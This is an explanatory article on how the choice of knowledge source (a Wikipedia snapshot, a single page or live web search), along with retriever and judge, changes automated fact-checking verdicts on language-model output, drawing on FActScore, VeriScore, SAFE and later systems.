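# How the choice of knowledge source changes the verdict on a claim

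## How a claim is checked and what the verdict depends on

Automated fact-checking software compares each statement in a text with a body of written evidence, the *knowledge source*. This may be a copy of Wikipedia, a list of chosen websites or the results of a web search. Much recent work applies such software to the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can mix correct and invented details in one fluent paragraph. Since no knowledge source contains everything, a true statement can fail the check, and a statement that fails against one source can pass against another.

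### Splitting, retrieving and judging

In the usual design, as *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes it, a program splits the text into short claims, retrieves evidence for each, and judges each claim against its evidence.

The short claims are called *atomic claims*. Each carries one piece of information, so that a reader can check it alone. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) built a checker for biographies written by language models. One example sentence says that the entertainer Ylona Garcia has appeared in three television programmes. It breaks into eight claims, among them that she has appeared in *ASAP* and that *ASAP* is a television show. Annotators found support in Wikipedia for four of the eight. They found none for the two claims that she appeared in the other programmes, and they set aside the last two as irrelevant because these only described those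 programmes. A single verdict on the whole sentence would have ignored either the four supported claims or the two unsupported ones. In the study, 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

Splitting can also damage a claim. Song and colleagues found the claim "His notable film credits include The Game", taken from a biography of Lanny Flaherty, which is hard to search for or judge without his name. Their program, VeriScore, therefore uses the neighbouring sentences to replace pronouns with names. Splitting can also remove the link between two facts. One sentence asserted that winning a karate championship in 1968 solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without confirming that the victory solidified the reputation.

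Retrieval comes next, because reading all of Wikipedia for every claim is impractical. A retriever ranks passages by how closely they match the claim, and the top few go to the judge. Min and colleagues split Wikipedia pages into passages of up to 256 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and passed on five. Song and colleagues entered each claim into Google Search and kept the titles, links and short extracts of up to ten results. The retrieved passages make up the *evidence packet*, and an automatic judge receives no other evidence.

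The *judge* is a person or a language model. In the main version of Min and colleagues' checker, the model receives the passages, then the claim, then the words "True or False?", and the program takes whichever answer the model rates as more probable. Their human judges were freelancers with fact-checking experience who consulted English Wikipedia. When two of them labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on which system had written the biography.

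### Five things that decide the verdict

The whole procedure fits in one line:

V = J(c, R(c, Kₜ))

Here V is the verdict, c the claim as worded, K the knowledge source, t the date of the copy in use, R the retriever and J the judge. The inner expression, R(c, Kₜ), is the evidence packet. The claim appears twice because its wording affects both the search and the judgement. Its truth is not a variable in the formula, so it affects the verdict only to the extent that the source records it and the retriever brings that record to the judge.

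Min and colleagues define their score using only two of the five, the claim and the source. They argue that the truthfulness of a statement should depend on a source that its users trust, and they assume that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim and that the source does not contradict itself. The retriever and the judge would not matter if an ideal reader checked claims against an ideal encyclopedia, but they do matter when software does the checking, and so does the date. Min and colleagues gave their software a *snapshot*, a frozen copy of English Wikipedia from 1 April 2023, about when their annotators finished, so that the software and the annotators would use roughly the same version.

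Their tests give some idea of how much the judge matters. Human annotators found 58.3% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies supported. Using the same snapshot and retrieval method, a small open model judged 75.4% supported, and ChatGPT judged 65.1% supported. When ChatGPT had no passages and relied only on its training, it judged 90.1% supported. Changing the retriever made hardly any difference. Across three retrieval systems, including a plain keyword method, the checker's score for identifying unsupported claims in InstructGPT's biographies ranged from 78.5 to 79.2 out of 100. But the retrievers searched only the Wikipedia page of each biography's subject, which leaves far less room for error than searching the whole web.

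### The labels and the score

A claim is *supported* if the evidence states or clearly implies every part of it. It is *refuted* if the evidence states something that contradicts it. Otherwise, there is *insufficient evidence*, which some papers call "inconclusive", "unverifiable" or "not enough information". Many checkers use only two labels, *supported* and *unsupported*, with *unsupported* covering both refuted claims and claims with insufficient evidence.

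Song and colleagues define each verdict by how the evidence bears on the parts of a claim. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" has three parts: the founder, the year and the place. The claim is supported if evidence backs every part and contradicts none. It is contradicted if evidence contradicts some part and none supports that part. It is inconclusive if no evidence addresses some part, or if one passage backs a part that another contradicts. These conditions overlap. If the passages confirm the founder, give a different year and leave out the place, the claim qualifies as both contradicted and inconclusive. The definition of "refuted" given above resolves the overlap, since one false part makes the whole claim false.

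In practice, Song and colleagues merged contradicted and inconclusive claims into "unsupported", because their annotators had found only 9 contradictions in 320 claims, compared with 135 inconclusive cases. Min and colleagues used a merged label from the start. An "unsupported" verdict from either system therefore does not show whether the judge saw contrary evidence.

*Factual precision* is the share of a text's claims that the judge finds supported, S/T, where S is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. Somebody has to decide what belongs in T. The sentence about Ylona Garcia scores 4/8, or 50%, if its two irrelevant claims count, and 4/6, or 67%, if they do not. Min and colleagues' instructions treat irrelevant claims as material to remove, yet their published averages come out right only if those claims stay in T. Song and colleagues calculate precision over verifiable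 claims alone, so that a piece of advice or a figure of speech does not lower the score. (Their printed formula for S contains an extra division by the number of claims, evidently a slip, since they describe S as a count.)

Omissions do not lower precision. Min and colleagues include a short biography of Mary I of England that scores well on precision but leaves out how she regained her place in the succession and came to the throne. A model can also raise its precision by writing less, or by declining to answer when it knows little about a person.

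### How a true claim ends up unsupported

A *coverage gap* arises when the source lacks the information needed to settle the claim. ChatGPT wrote that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, *Cut: One Woman's Fight Against FGM in Britain Today*. Min and colleagues found the book on Google Books but not in Wikipedia. A better retriever or judge could not have confirmed the claim from Wikipedia alone.

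In a *retrieval miss*, the source contains the information, but it never reaches the evidence packet. Song and colleagues describe the claim "Google Angular supports dependency injection", about a software framework. The search extracts did not show that Google maintains Angular, so the annotators called the claim inconclusive, although a notice at the bottom of the web page the search had returned confirmed the connection. Fetching more of the page would fix this without a change of source. The judge cannot tell the two failures apart, because in both cases the passages it receives lack the information.

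The source itself can be out of date or contradict itself. Even a checker that otherwise works well will find no support in the snapshot of 1 April 2023 for an appointment made that May. Min and colleagues give an example of a contradiction, the claim that Tim Fischer was Australia's ambassador to the Holy See from 2009 to 2012. Wikipedia gave those dates in one place and 2008 to 2012 in another, and two annotators reached different verdicts. Under Song and colleagues' rules, such a claim is inconclusive, and it becomes unsupported when the labels are merged.

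Finally, the judge can err even when the evidence is adequate. In one variant that Min and colleagues tried, the program turned each claim into a question and compared the model's answer with the one in the claim. For the claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the question was what his job was. The model answered "Vice President", and the program rejected the claim, although he was both.

Min and colleagues also categorized 30 wrong verdicts that ChatGPT gave as a judge. In 21 of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. In five, other passages distracted the model from the right one, and in only one did it simply misjudge the right passage. This suggests that retrieval is the weak step. However, the 30 verdicts included errors of any kind, and in most of its errors ChatGPT accepted claims it should have rejected, so the proportions may not hold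 for true claims that a checker rejects.

It is also not always clear whether a judge has made an error. About 70% of the disagreements between human annotators were over claims whose support was debatable. One such claim was that Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article calls him one, but he commercialised the metal detector rather than inventing it.

### One claim and two meanings of "Wikipedia"

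Zamfir Arbore (1848–1933), a political activist born in Bukovina, settled in Romania and worked in Bucharest for the newspaper *Românul*. PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine, wrote in a biography of him that he was on the paper's staff. An annotator checked this claim against English Wikipedia and marked it as unsupported.

Min and colleagues later rechecked 30 randomly chosen claims that carried this label. They found evidence for the Arbore claim in the article on *Românul*, which mentions that he joined its staff, and noted that his own article did not include this. They counted the case as one of three annotation errors among the 30. Such errors, they wrote, typically occur when the subject's own page leaves out a fact, probably because it is minor.

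Whether the annotator's verdict was an error depends on the knowledge source, K. If K is the whole encyclopedia, the claim is supported, and the annotator committed a retrieval miss by not looking far enough. If K is only the article on Arbore, the verdict was correct, and the article, as Min and colleagues describe it, has a coverage gap. Min and colleagues used the whole encyclopedia when they reviewed their annotators, but their automatic checker draws its five passages only from the page of the person in question, so it cannot retrieve the supporting sentence from the newspaper's article. If the pages are as they describe them, a flawless automatic judge would have returned the same verdict that they counted as a human mistake. PerplexityAI's biographies averaged about 41 claims, so the choice of source for this one claim changes the precision of a biography of that length by about two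 and a half percentage points.

The verdict can also depend on when the page is checked. The article on Arbore now describes him as an editor of *Românul* in the 1880s, so a checker using only that page could find support for the claim. Either someone added the line after Min and colleagues looked, or they missed it and the claim was supported all along, even on the narrow reading of "Wikipedia".

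There are three main views on how to handle this dependence. One is to check against Wikipedia alone, because it covers people widely, is reasonably consistent with itself and lets others repeat the check on the same snapshot. Another is to search the live web, so that a claim does not fail just because one encyclopedia omits it. The third is to report refuted claims separately from claims with insufficient evidence, whatever the source, because finding a contradiction is different from finding nothing.

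## The case for checking against Wikipedia alone

Min and colleagues measure precision against a trusted source rather than a single global truth. Two readers who trust different sources can get different scores for the same text, and both scores can be correct. The idea comes from research on automated fact-checking, where sources often conflict.

### The score and its assumptions

For a single text, the score is factual precision (S/T), written as a sum over the claims:

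f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ [K supports a], summed over every claim a in A

Here y is the text, A the list of its atomic claims, |A| the length of that list and K the knowledge source. The bracket equals 1 if K supports the claim and 0 if it does not. The score of a language model M is the average of f over many prompts x, leaving out those that M declines to answer:

FActScore(M) = E[ f(M(x)) | M answers x ]

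The average gives every text the same weight, whatever its length. Suppose a model writes one biography with 8 of 10 claims supported and another with 10 of 40. Its score is the average of 80% and 25%, or 52.5%, although the source supports only 18 of the 50 claims, or 36%. Because refusals and short answers can raise the score, Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims with it.

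Min and colleagues assume that whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies because these consist mostly of specific, objective statements, such as dates, offices and film roles, which leave little room to dispute whether the source supports them. Biographies also let them test many nationalities, professions and degrees of fame. They chose Wikipedia because it covers people reasonably well and seldom contradicts itself. Neither choice makes the claims equally important, yet a wrong year of death lowers a biography's score as much as a wrong minor film role.

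Min and colleagues' principle is that a checker should name a source suited to the subject. They chose Wikipedia for biographies, and they suggest a collection of news articles for recent events and a collection of papers for scientific findings. In a small trial, they asked ChatGPT to summarise ten papers on language processing and checked the answers against the ACL Anthology, the field's archive. They judged that the archive supported 66.2% of the claims, while their software estimated 73.6%. They do not recommend the score for debatable or open-ended text, or for a source whose documents often conflict.

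### The human study of 2023

For the main study, Min and colleagues drew 183 people from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, including only those with a Wikipedia page. They spread the sample over five levels of fame and four regions of the world. They then gave three systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by each name. InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both from OpenAI, answered from what they learned in training, while PerplexityAI could search the web.

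One group of annotators corrected errors in how the text had been automatically split into claims, and another labelled each claim Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. A claim was Irrelevant if it elaborated on an earlier unsupported claim or had nothing to do with the request. For example, one biography of John Estes described the career of an actor called William Estes. The annotation cost about $4 per biography.

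| System | Score | Supported | Not-supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 96% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 90% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 88% |

Min and colleagues had expected PerplexityAI to do better, because a system that copied the right Wikipedia page would score 100%. But irrelevant claims lowered its score more than unsupported ones did. Without the irrelevant claims, the three scores would be roughly 49%, 65% and 85%, which keeps the order the same but makes PerplexityAI look much more reliable.

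All three systems did worse on less famous people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous group to 16% for the least famous. PerplexityAI's fell by half, even though it could look people up. Precision was also lower towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that the facts that usually come first, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in training data, and that early mistakes lead to later ones.

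### Why thirty claims failed

Min and colleagues rechecked 30 claims, all from PerplexityAI, including the one about Zamfir Arbore's newspaper. They sorted the claims by cause to find out what the system was getting wrong.

| Cause | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts a word, date or number | 10 | 33.3% | Eric Hacker was "Pitcher of the Year"; Wikipedia has "Pitcher of the Week" |
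| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts the meaning | 3 | 10.0% | A "successful" film that Wikipedia calls a commercial failure |
| The page does not mention something it should mention if true | 7 | 23.3% | Julia Faye's part in *Cleopatra* (1934) |
| The claim is subjective | 5 | 16.7% | Praise for the actor Chadwick Boseman, copied from a journalist |
| The claim is irrelevant | 1 | 3.3% | A remark that Zamfir Arbore's life is poorly documented |
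| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 1 | 3.3% | The awards Sajid Nadiadwala won for the film *Kick* |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 | 10.0% | Arbore's place on the staff of *Românul* |

In 13 of the 30 cases, an annotator could point to a sentence that contradicted the claim. This supports using Wikipedia, because its articles were often detailed enough to reveal a wrong date or a confused award. Only one failure came from an error in Wikipedia.

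However, the sorting could not show how often Wikipedia omits something true. Min and colleagues describe the seven claims that the pages did not mention as "page-level contradiction", which assumes that a fact's absence from a page counts against it. If Faye did have a part in *Cleopatra* but no editor had recorded it, the claim would still have been put in that category, and detecting the error would require a second source.

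### A copy that others can rerun

Wikipedia also has a practical advantage over the live web, because anyone can download all of it and keep the copy. *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (2026), a paper about a game of moving between articles by their links, explains that Wikipedia has limited server capacity and asks projects of this kind to download its data dumps, which are files containing the text of the articles, instead of querying the site. Several versions of these dumps exist with different contents, so researchers who want others to be able to repeat their work should name the file as well as the date.

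*SimpleWikiSearch* (2026) builds a test environment on such a copy, where a language model can search, open a page and submit an answer. The links look like ordinary Wikipedia links but lead to the stored text, so later edits to the live articles don't change what the model reads.

Snapshots also remain usable for years. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retested five methods for training models to make fewer factual errors, and checked newly written biographies against a 2023 dump of English Wikipedia. But for one of the methods they had to use a different judge of helpfulness, because the original model was no longer available. A snapshot fixes two of the five things that decide a verdict, the source and its date. The judge also needs to stay the same, which is possible with a downloadable model but not with a commercial one that its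 owner can withdraw.

With a fixed source and an automatic judge, Min and colleagues scored 6,500 biographies, which would have cost about $26,000 to check with human annotators. They compared twelve language models with human-written biographies, and two versions of their software ranked the thirteen almost identically (a correlation of 0.99). They concluded that every model was much less factual than the human writers. The comparison with humans is less fair than those between models, because the human texts came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, which gave them an obvious advantage when they were checked against Wikipedia.

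Supporters of Wikipedia can also point to its editing rules. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of software that writes material for the encyclopedia, notes that statements there must be accurate and cite trustworthy outside sources. An arbitrary web page need not meet this standard. Editors do not always catch violations. For example, Wikipedia said in one place that the film *Kick* had brought Nadiadwala various awards for a first-time director, and cited a news article that did not support this. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia correctly listed only one award.

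### Recent work that keeps Wikipedia

Several successors to Min and colleagues' checker search the web instead, but researchers were still using Wikipedia in 2025 and 2026, for different reasons.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) deliberately leave web search out of *HalluLens*. They distinguish *factuality*, correctness according to an established source, from *hallucination*, output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it received. Suppose a user asks, after the 2024 Paris games, which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training ended in September 2023 answers Tokyo. The answer is wrong, but by their definition it is not a hallucination, because it matches the training data. Checking against today's web would penalise the model for being out of date, which they do not want to measure.

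Their test of long answers, LongWiki, therefore uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data. It draws 250 questions from Wikipedia pages and gives the judge up to five Wikipedia passages for each claim in the answers. Among 13 models, precision ranged from 38% for Mistral-Nemo to 71% for GPT-4o. If a claim is in Wikipedia, it was very probably in the model's training data. But LongWiki counts a claim that is missing from Wikipedia as unsupported, even though the training data may have included it in a book or on another website.

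*It's All Training* (2026) avoids much of this uncertainty. It describes a model trained on synthetic text seeded with 52,183 Wikipedia articles, and its test covers subjects drawn from those articles. A judge compares each claim with the subject's own article, which is a natural standard because the training text was made from it. The judge labels each claim Supported, Contradicted or Inconclusive, so someone checking against Wikipedia can keep contradicted claims separate from inconclusive ones.

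Other researchers use Wikipedia to train models as well as to test them. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's written reasoning into atomic claims and gives the model up to one point, depending on the share of claims that a knowledge base supports. According to Amatya and colleagues, *KnowRL* looks up Wikipedia pages by title to calculate this reward. The model also gains two points for a correct final answer or one for a refusal, loses one for a wrong answer, and gains or loses one for its formatting.

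In one test on 300 short factual questions, Ren and colleagues' training cut a model's wrong answers from 78% to 58%. Refusals rose from 20% to 41%, so the share of correct answers stayed below 2%. The training taught the model to refuse more often, which is useful, but did not teach it more facts. The reward for refusing probably explains much of this. The Wikipedia part of the reward has its own effect, because a true reasoning step that the retrieved pages do not support earns no more than an invented one.

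Training also requires far more checks than testing, which makes a local copy of Wikipedia attractive. Another method that Amatya and colleagues examined uses about 3,700 prompts and four answers to each. They counted roughly 25 claims per answer in the method's test answers. At that rate, one training run produces about 370,000 claims to check, and a researcher can look them all up in the local copy without paying for web searches.

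*Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to meet a target that the user sets, such as 90% of claims correct, and uses Wikipedia to decide which claims are correct. A 90% target therefore means that Wikipedia should support 90% of the model's claims. A user who asks about a little-known village might get a short answer because Wikipedia has little information about it, even if the model could have given more correct details.

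*Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) instead measures how many facts from a recent Wikipedia article also appear in an article written by an AI research agent, so omissions lower the score. It uses recent articles so that the models being tested will not have seen them in training, an advantage that a fixed set of articles would lose once newer models had trained on it. The test separately checks the agent's statements against the web pages they cite, and this check does not depend on what Wikipedia contains.

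### People without full articles

The main objection to this view is that it penalises true statements about people and subjects that Wikipedia covers thinly. If a local politician has a three-sentence article, it won't support most true claims about her career. If she has no article, a checker that searches only the subject's own page has nothing to retrieve, so every claim fails. Min and colleagues did not face this second case because everyone in their sample had a page.

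*LLMPEDIA* (2026) shows the problem on a larger scale. It checked 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that language models had written about 2,010 subjects, using Wikipedia for 1,277 subjects and selected websites for the rest. The subjects spread outwards from a starting point and became more obscure with each step. As they did, the share of claims confirmed fell from 94% to 56%, while the share found false stayed under 2%. More than 40% of claims about the most obscure subjects were unverifiable. *LLMPEDIA* concludes that models do not make more false claims about obscure subjects. The figures do not establish this, because an unverifiable claim may be an invention that no source contradicts. But they do show how badly a score with only two labels can mislead, since the score for the most obscure subjects would be 56% whether the unverifiable claims were all true or all false.

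Wikipedia's usefulness also depends on the subject. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Vladika and Matthes that Wikipedia works better for popular claims, and PubMed, a database of medical research, for technical ones. Amatya and colleagues found that, even for biographies, Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

Min and colleagues had anticipated the objection and tested it by searching the whole web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about people in their two least famous groups. They found support elsewhere for three, including the claim about Hibo Wardere's memoir. From this and their other searches, they concluded that Wikipedia mentions most of the important information available about the people in their study.

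Three in 30 comes from a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Even so, gaps in Wikipedia are unlikely to explain most of the drop in ChatGPT's score from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the least famous. If one in ten of the failed claims about the least famous were true, their score would rise by at most about 8 points. At 27%, it would rise by about 22 points, to 38%, still far below 80%. The one-in-ten rate may not hold for newer models, because the fewer falsehoods a model writes, the larger the share of its unsupported claims that will be true.

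The other reply is that the score is defined to measure support from the source, not truth in general, so it correctly counts a true claim missing from the source as unsupported. This answers the objection as long as everyone reads the score that way. But it is easy to treat unsupported claims as false, and Min and colleagues do so when they write that commercial models are "riddled with errors" based on scores that count every unsupported claim against the model. That conclusion needs separate evidence that few of the unsupported claims were true.

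Some researchers handle the problem by choosing which topics to test. Bang and colleagues sort Wikipedia pages into ten levels by how central they are in the encyclopedia's network of links, and LongWiki uses only the top five. They say they did this because models decline too many questions about obscure topics, but the choice also excludes the pages where coverage is likely to be thinnest.

Comparisons between models are safer than absolute scores, because every model is checked against a source with the same gaps. But the gaps affect the scores equally only if the models make similar kinds of claims. If one model repeats the standard facts about a mayor and another adds true details found only in the local newspaper, the first will get the higher score.

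## The case for checking against live web search

Supporters of checking against live web search think an encyclopedia is too narrow a source for deciding whether a language model has made something up. A web search can find the local newspaper that covered a mayor's career or the publisher's page for a memoir. Supporters also want to check answers about history, science and current affairs, which often have no single matching encyclopedia page.

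### What the wider source adds

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared verdicts from both kinds of source with human verdicts. Three annotators with full internet access labelled 786 claims from 18 machine-written biographies, and their majority vote counted as correct. Min and colleagues' checker, using Wikipedia alone, agreed with the annotators on 70.0% of the claims, while SAFE, which uses Google Search, agreed on 84.5%.

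Part of the gap is because Min and colleagues' checker reads only the subject's own page. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty said that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which the film's Wikipedia page supports but Flaherty's does not. The annotators' instructions also named Google results as a source, which favours a checker that can search the web too. Even so, the test measures how often each checker agrees with a careful reader with a browser.

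Zhao and colleagues also built BAFE, a checker that tries Wikipedia first and sends only the unsupported claims to Google. BAFE agreed with the annotators on 89.3% of claims and cost about 7 cents per biography, compared with 49 cents for SAFE. However, the second stage can only change a verdict from unsupported to supported, so it can't correct a claim that the first stage wrongly accepted.

Web search also makes it easier to test other kinds of writing. Song and colleagues checked answers to history questions, explanations for lay readers, and continuations of passages from 20 non-fiction books published in 2023 and 2024. Their score combines precision with a reward for saying enough:

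F₁ = 2PR / (P + R), where P = S/T and R = min(S/N, 1)

As before, S is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. N is the median number of claims the tested models make in response to that kind of prompt. When N is 21, an answer with 10 claims, all supported, scores 0.65. An answer with 30 claims, 20 of them supported, scores higher, at 0.78.

On biographies, the model Vicuna-7B scored 23.0 out of 100 and the smaller Qwen1.5-1.8B scored 14.1. On the book passages, Qwen scored higher, with 52.6 to Vicuna's 39.0. Answer length may explain some of this reversal, but a test limited to biographies would not have shown it.

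How much search helps also depends on the claims. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, with and without web search on six collections of claims.

| Collection | Kind of claim | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | Claims examined by professional fact-checkers | 48.0% | 57.8% |
| SciFact | Scientific findings | 52.7% | 68.6% |
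| QuanTemp++ | Numbers and dates | 35.5% | 49.9% |
| ClaimPlus | Claims from November 2023 to January 2025 | 33.8% | 55.0% |
| Climate-FEVER | Climate | 43.9% | 42.3% |
| HealthFC | Health | 40.5% | 30.0% |

The largest gain was on the recent claims, as supporters of web search would expect. The two losses probably stem from how the collections define a correct answer. Climate-FEVER bases its labels on five Wikipedia passages per claim. If those passages don't settle a claim and the model does so with good evidence from elsewhere, its verdict counts as wrong. In HealthFC, medical experts relied on systematic reviews and clinical trials, and labelled 423 of 750 claims as having insufficient evidence. The model recognised 35% of these without search but only 15% with it. It may have found sound evidence that the experts did not use, or accepted pages that they would have rejected.

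Wang, Qiu and colleagues avoided this problem in SciFact by dropping the claims labelled as lacking evidence. They reasoned that evidence missing from SciFact's collection of research abstracts might still exist on the web. The same reasoning applies to the climate and health claims, but they kept those.

### How SAFE and VeriScore search

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, dates from 2024. According to Song and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, it uses a language model that splits an answer into facts, rewrites vague references and discards facts it classifies as irrelevant. For each remaining fact, the model writes a Google query and reads the top three results, repeating this five times by default. Checking one biography took almost 29 minutes when the steps ran one after another.

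VeriScore has a simpler procedure. It submits each claim, word for word, to Serper, a commercial service that returns Google results in a form that software can read. It then gives the judge only the claim and a single list of the titles, links and snippets (Google's short extracts) from up to ten results, without opening the pages.

Using the claim as the query saves a step, but any error in the claim also goes into the search. If a model gives the wrong founding year for a company, the query contains that year, and Google may rank pages higher because they mention it.

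Song and colleagues asked annotators whether each search result supported or contradicted the claim, and counted it as informative if it did either. The first result was informative for 35.6% of claims, the second to fifth for more than 30% each, the sixth to ninth for between 27.0% and 29.2%, and the last for 13.3%. Because this share falls slowly through the ninth result, a checker that keeps only the top three discards many informative results, though some may repeat what the others say.

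Many verdicts were still inconclusive, so later systems try to get more evidence from the web by reading whole pages, searching again, or letting a model choose its own queries.

### More evidence for the judge

Search snippets leave out much of what a page contains. In *Give Me More Details (2023)*, annotators found enough information in snippets to verify 46% of the real-world claims they examined, and enough in full documents to verify 82%. But 78% of the documents were not directly related to the claim, and the difference between snippets and full documents was smaller when the annotators had to predict the verdict.

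Zhao and colleagues describe a case where search snippets were not enough to support the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support it, but SAFE's snippets gave little more than his birth date and his film and television work. Some also included Google's note "Missing: career plays", which means only that the page lacks those search terms. SAFE marked the claim as unsupported. BAFE deletes such notes before the judging step.

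Extra queries do not necessarily help. To check how many Academy Award nominations the film *City of God* received, SAFE searched five times and kept retrieving the same line about "75 wins & 50 nominations", which covers awards of every kind. It counted all 50 as Academy Award nominations and rejected the correct figure of four. BAFE searched once, and one of its five results, a snippet from the film's Wikipedia page, gave the right number.

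In *FaStFact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) fetch whole web pages because they consider the evidence in earlier systems insufficient. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether fetching pages helps. Their checker searches for a whole sentence without first splitting it into atomic claims. It then lists the pairs of items, such as people, things and dates, that the sentence connects. If the connections are simple, the judge rules on the sentence directly. Otherwise, the judge rules on each pair, and the program turns the unresolved pairs into new claims and searches for those.

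The test used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. It varied the evidence and the second search, with the sorting of sentences into simple and complex switched off.

| Evidence from the first search | Second search | Supported sentences recognised | Unsupported sentences recognised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 snippets | No | 94.5% | 16.1% | 55.3% |
| 20 snippets | No | 97.0% | 10.9% | 53.9% |
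| Passages from 5 full pages | No | 93.3% | 8.9% | 51.1% |
| 10 snippets | Yes | 88.9% | 52.0% | 70.5% |
| 20 snippets | Yes | 90.7% | 43.2% | 67.0% |
| Passages from 5 full pages | Yes | 89.7% | 41.4% | 65.6% |

Doubling the number of snippets made the judge more likely to accept sentences, including unsupported ones. Giving it full pages worked even worse. Wang, Du and colleagues suggest that irrelevant material in the additional text interferes with the judgement. The second search helped far more. When the judge had ten snippets, the search raised the share of unsupported sentences it recognised from 16% to 52%.

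Extra evidence may not explain all of that gain, because the program also rewrites the unresolved part of the sentence as a narrower question. The results may also differ with a stronger judge. About 82% of the sentences in the collection were supported, so accepting every sentence would have given an overall accuracy of about 82%. GPT-4o-mini accepted nearly everything in the first three rows, and all three set-ups were slightly less accurate than that.

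A separate comparison also found little benefit from full pages. When Wang, Du and colleagues replaced the full pages in FaStFact with ten snippets, its average accuracy across supported and unsupported sentences rose from 64.3% to 65.0%. Full pages may well contain more evidence, as the 2023 human study found, but they help a checker only if it selects the right passage and the judge reads it correctly.

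### Letting the model decide when to stop

A person checking a claim usually looks at the first results before deciding whether to search again. The checker in *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) works similarly. At each step, a language model either gives a verdict or writes another query, depending on how confident it is. FIRE performed slightly better than other checkers and cut search costs by a factor of 16.5 on average.

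Much of the saving comes from using what the model already knows. *EAVer* (2026) relies on that knowledge even more. The model rates its confidence in each claim and groups the claims by the person or thing they concern. If it is highly confident in every claim in a group, it gives the verdicts without searching. Otherwise, it runs one search for the whole group.

When a system doesn't search for evidence on a claim, it relies on the model's memory. This is risky because ChatGPT, with no passages to read, accepted far more of the claims in biographies it had generated than human annotators did. Newer models contain more facts, but a confident model can still make the same error as the model it is checking. A system that skips searches should at least report which verdicts are based on retrieved evidence.

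*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a checker modelled on FIRE, but with a simple keyword retriever instead of live search. The model read three passages per claim in the first round and could then ask for up to eight. Compared with a single search, allowing the second round raised accuracy from 38.1% to 47.6% on 63 AVeriTeC claims and lowered it from 60.0% to 56.4% on 55 climate claims. These are differences of only six and two verdicts, so they are weak evidence about whether a second round generally helps. Accuracy improved much more clearly when the same model received the correct evidence directly, reaching 87.3% on the AVeriTeC claims and 70.9% on the climate claims.

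OpenFC gives the model more control by letting it choose at each step whether to search, open a page or give its verdict, with a limit of 30 searches and page visits. When the model opens a page, it specifies what information to find, and a second model summarizes the page accordingly. This lets OpenFC use long pages, but the summary can omit or distort a detail that the verdict depends on.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues trained OpenFC from Qwen3-8B in two stages. In the first, it learned from 4,361 worked examples in which GPT-5.1, a larger OpenAI model, had reviewed and, where necessary, corrected every step after the first. They kept only examples that reached the right verdict after more than three searches or page visits. In the second stage, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a bonus of up to 0.15 for efficiency. Attempts with three or fewer searches and visits received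 no bonus, which removed the incentive to stop almost immediately.

Searching more did not by itself produce better verdicts. The trained model used an average of 9.07 actions per claim (6.72 searches and 2.35 page visits), and its average accuracy over the six collections was 70.4%. A larger research agent, MiroThink, used 17.47 actions and reached 60.5%, while another, Tongyi DeepResearch, used 8.90 and reached 52.4%. What the model searched for probably mattered too. On QuanTemp++, the second stage of training cut the share of queries that exactly repeated an earlier one from 8.3% to 0.2%.

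However, OpenFC's training claims came from three of the six collections. It averaged about 84% on new claims from those three and 57% on the other three. It had probably learned something about how each training collection assigns labels, as well as how to search. On the other three, its average was close to the 56% that GPT-5.4, a much larger model, achieved with its own web search.

### Searches that nobody can repeat exactly

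Live search is less stable than a Wikipedia snapshot. The search company can change its index and ranking without notice, and website owners can edit or delete their pages. Running the same checker on the same claim a month later may therefore give the judge different evidence.

Some researchers avoid web search so that their checks are easier to repeat. *IUQ* (2026), a study of how to measure a language model's uncertainty, uses questions from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. LongFact's creators had proposed checking the answers with Google. *IUQ* instead uses 50 prompts whose subjects have their own Wikipedia pages, "to maintain consistency and reproducibility". This leaves out the subjects for which a wider source would be most useful.

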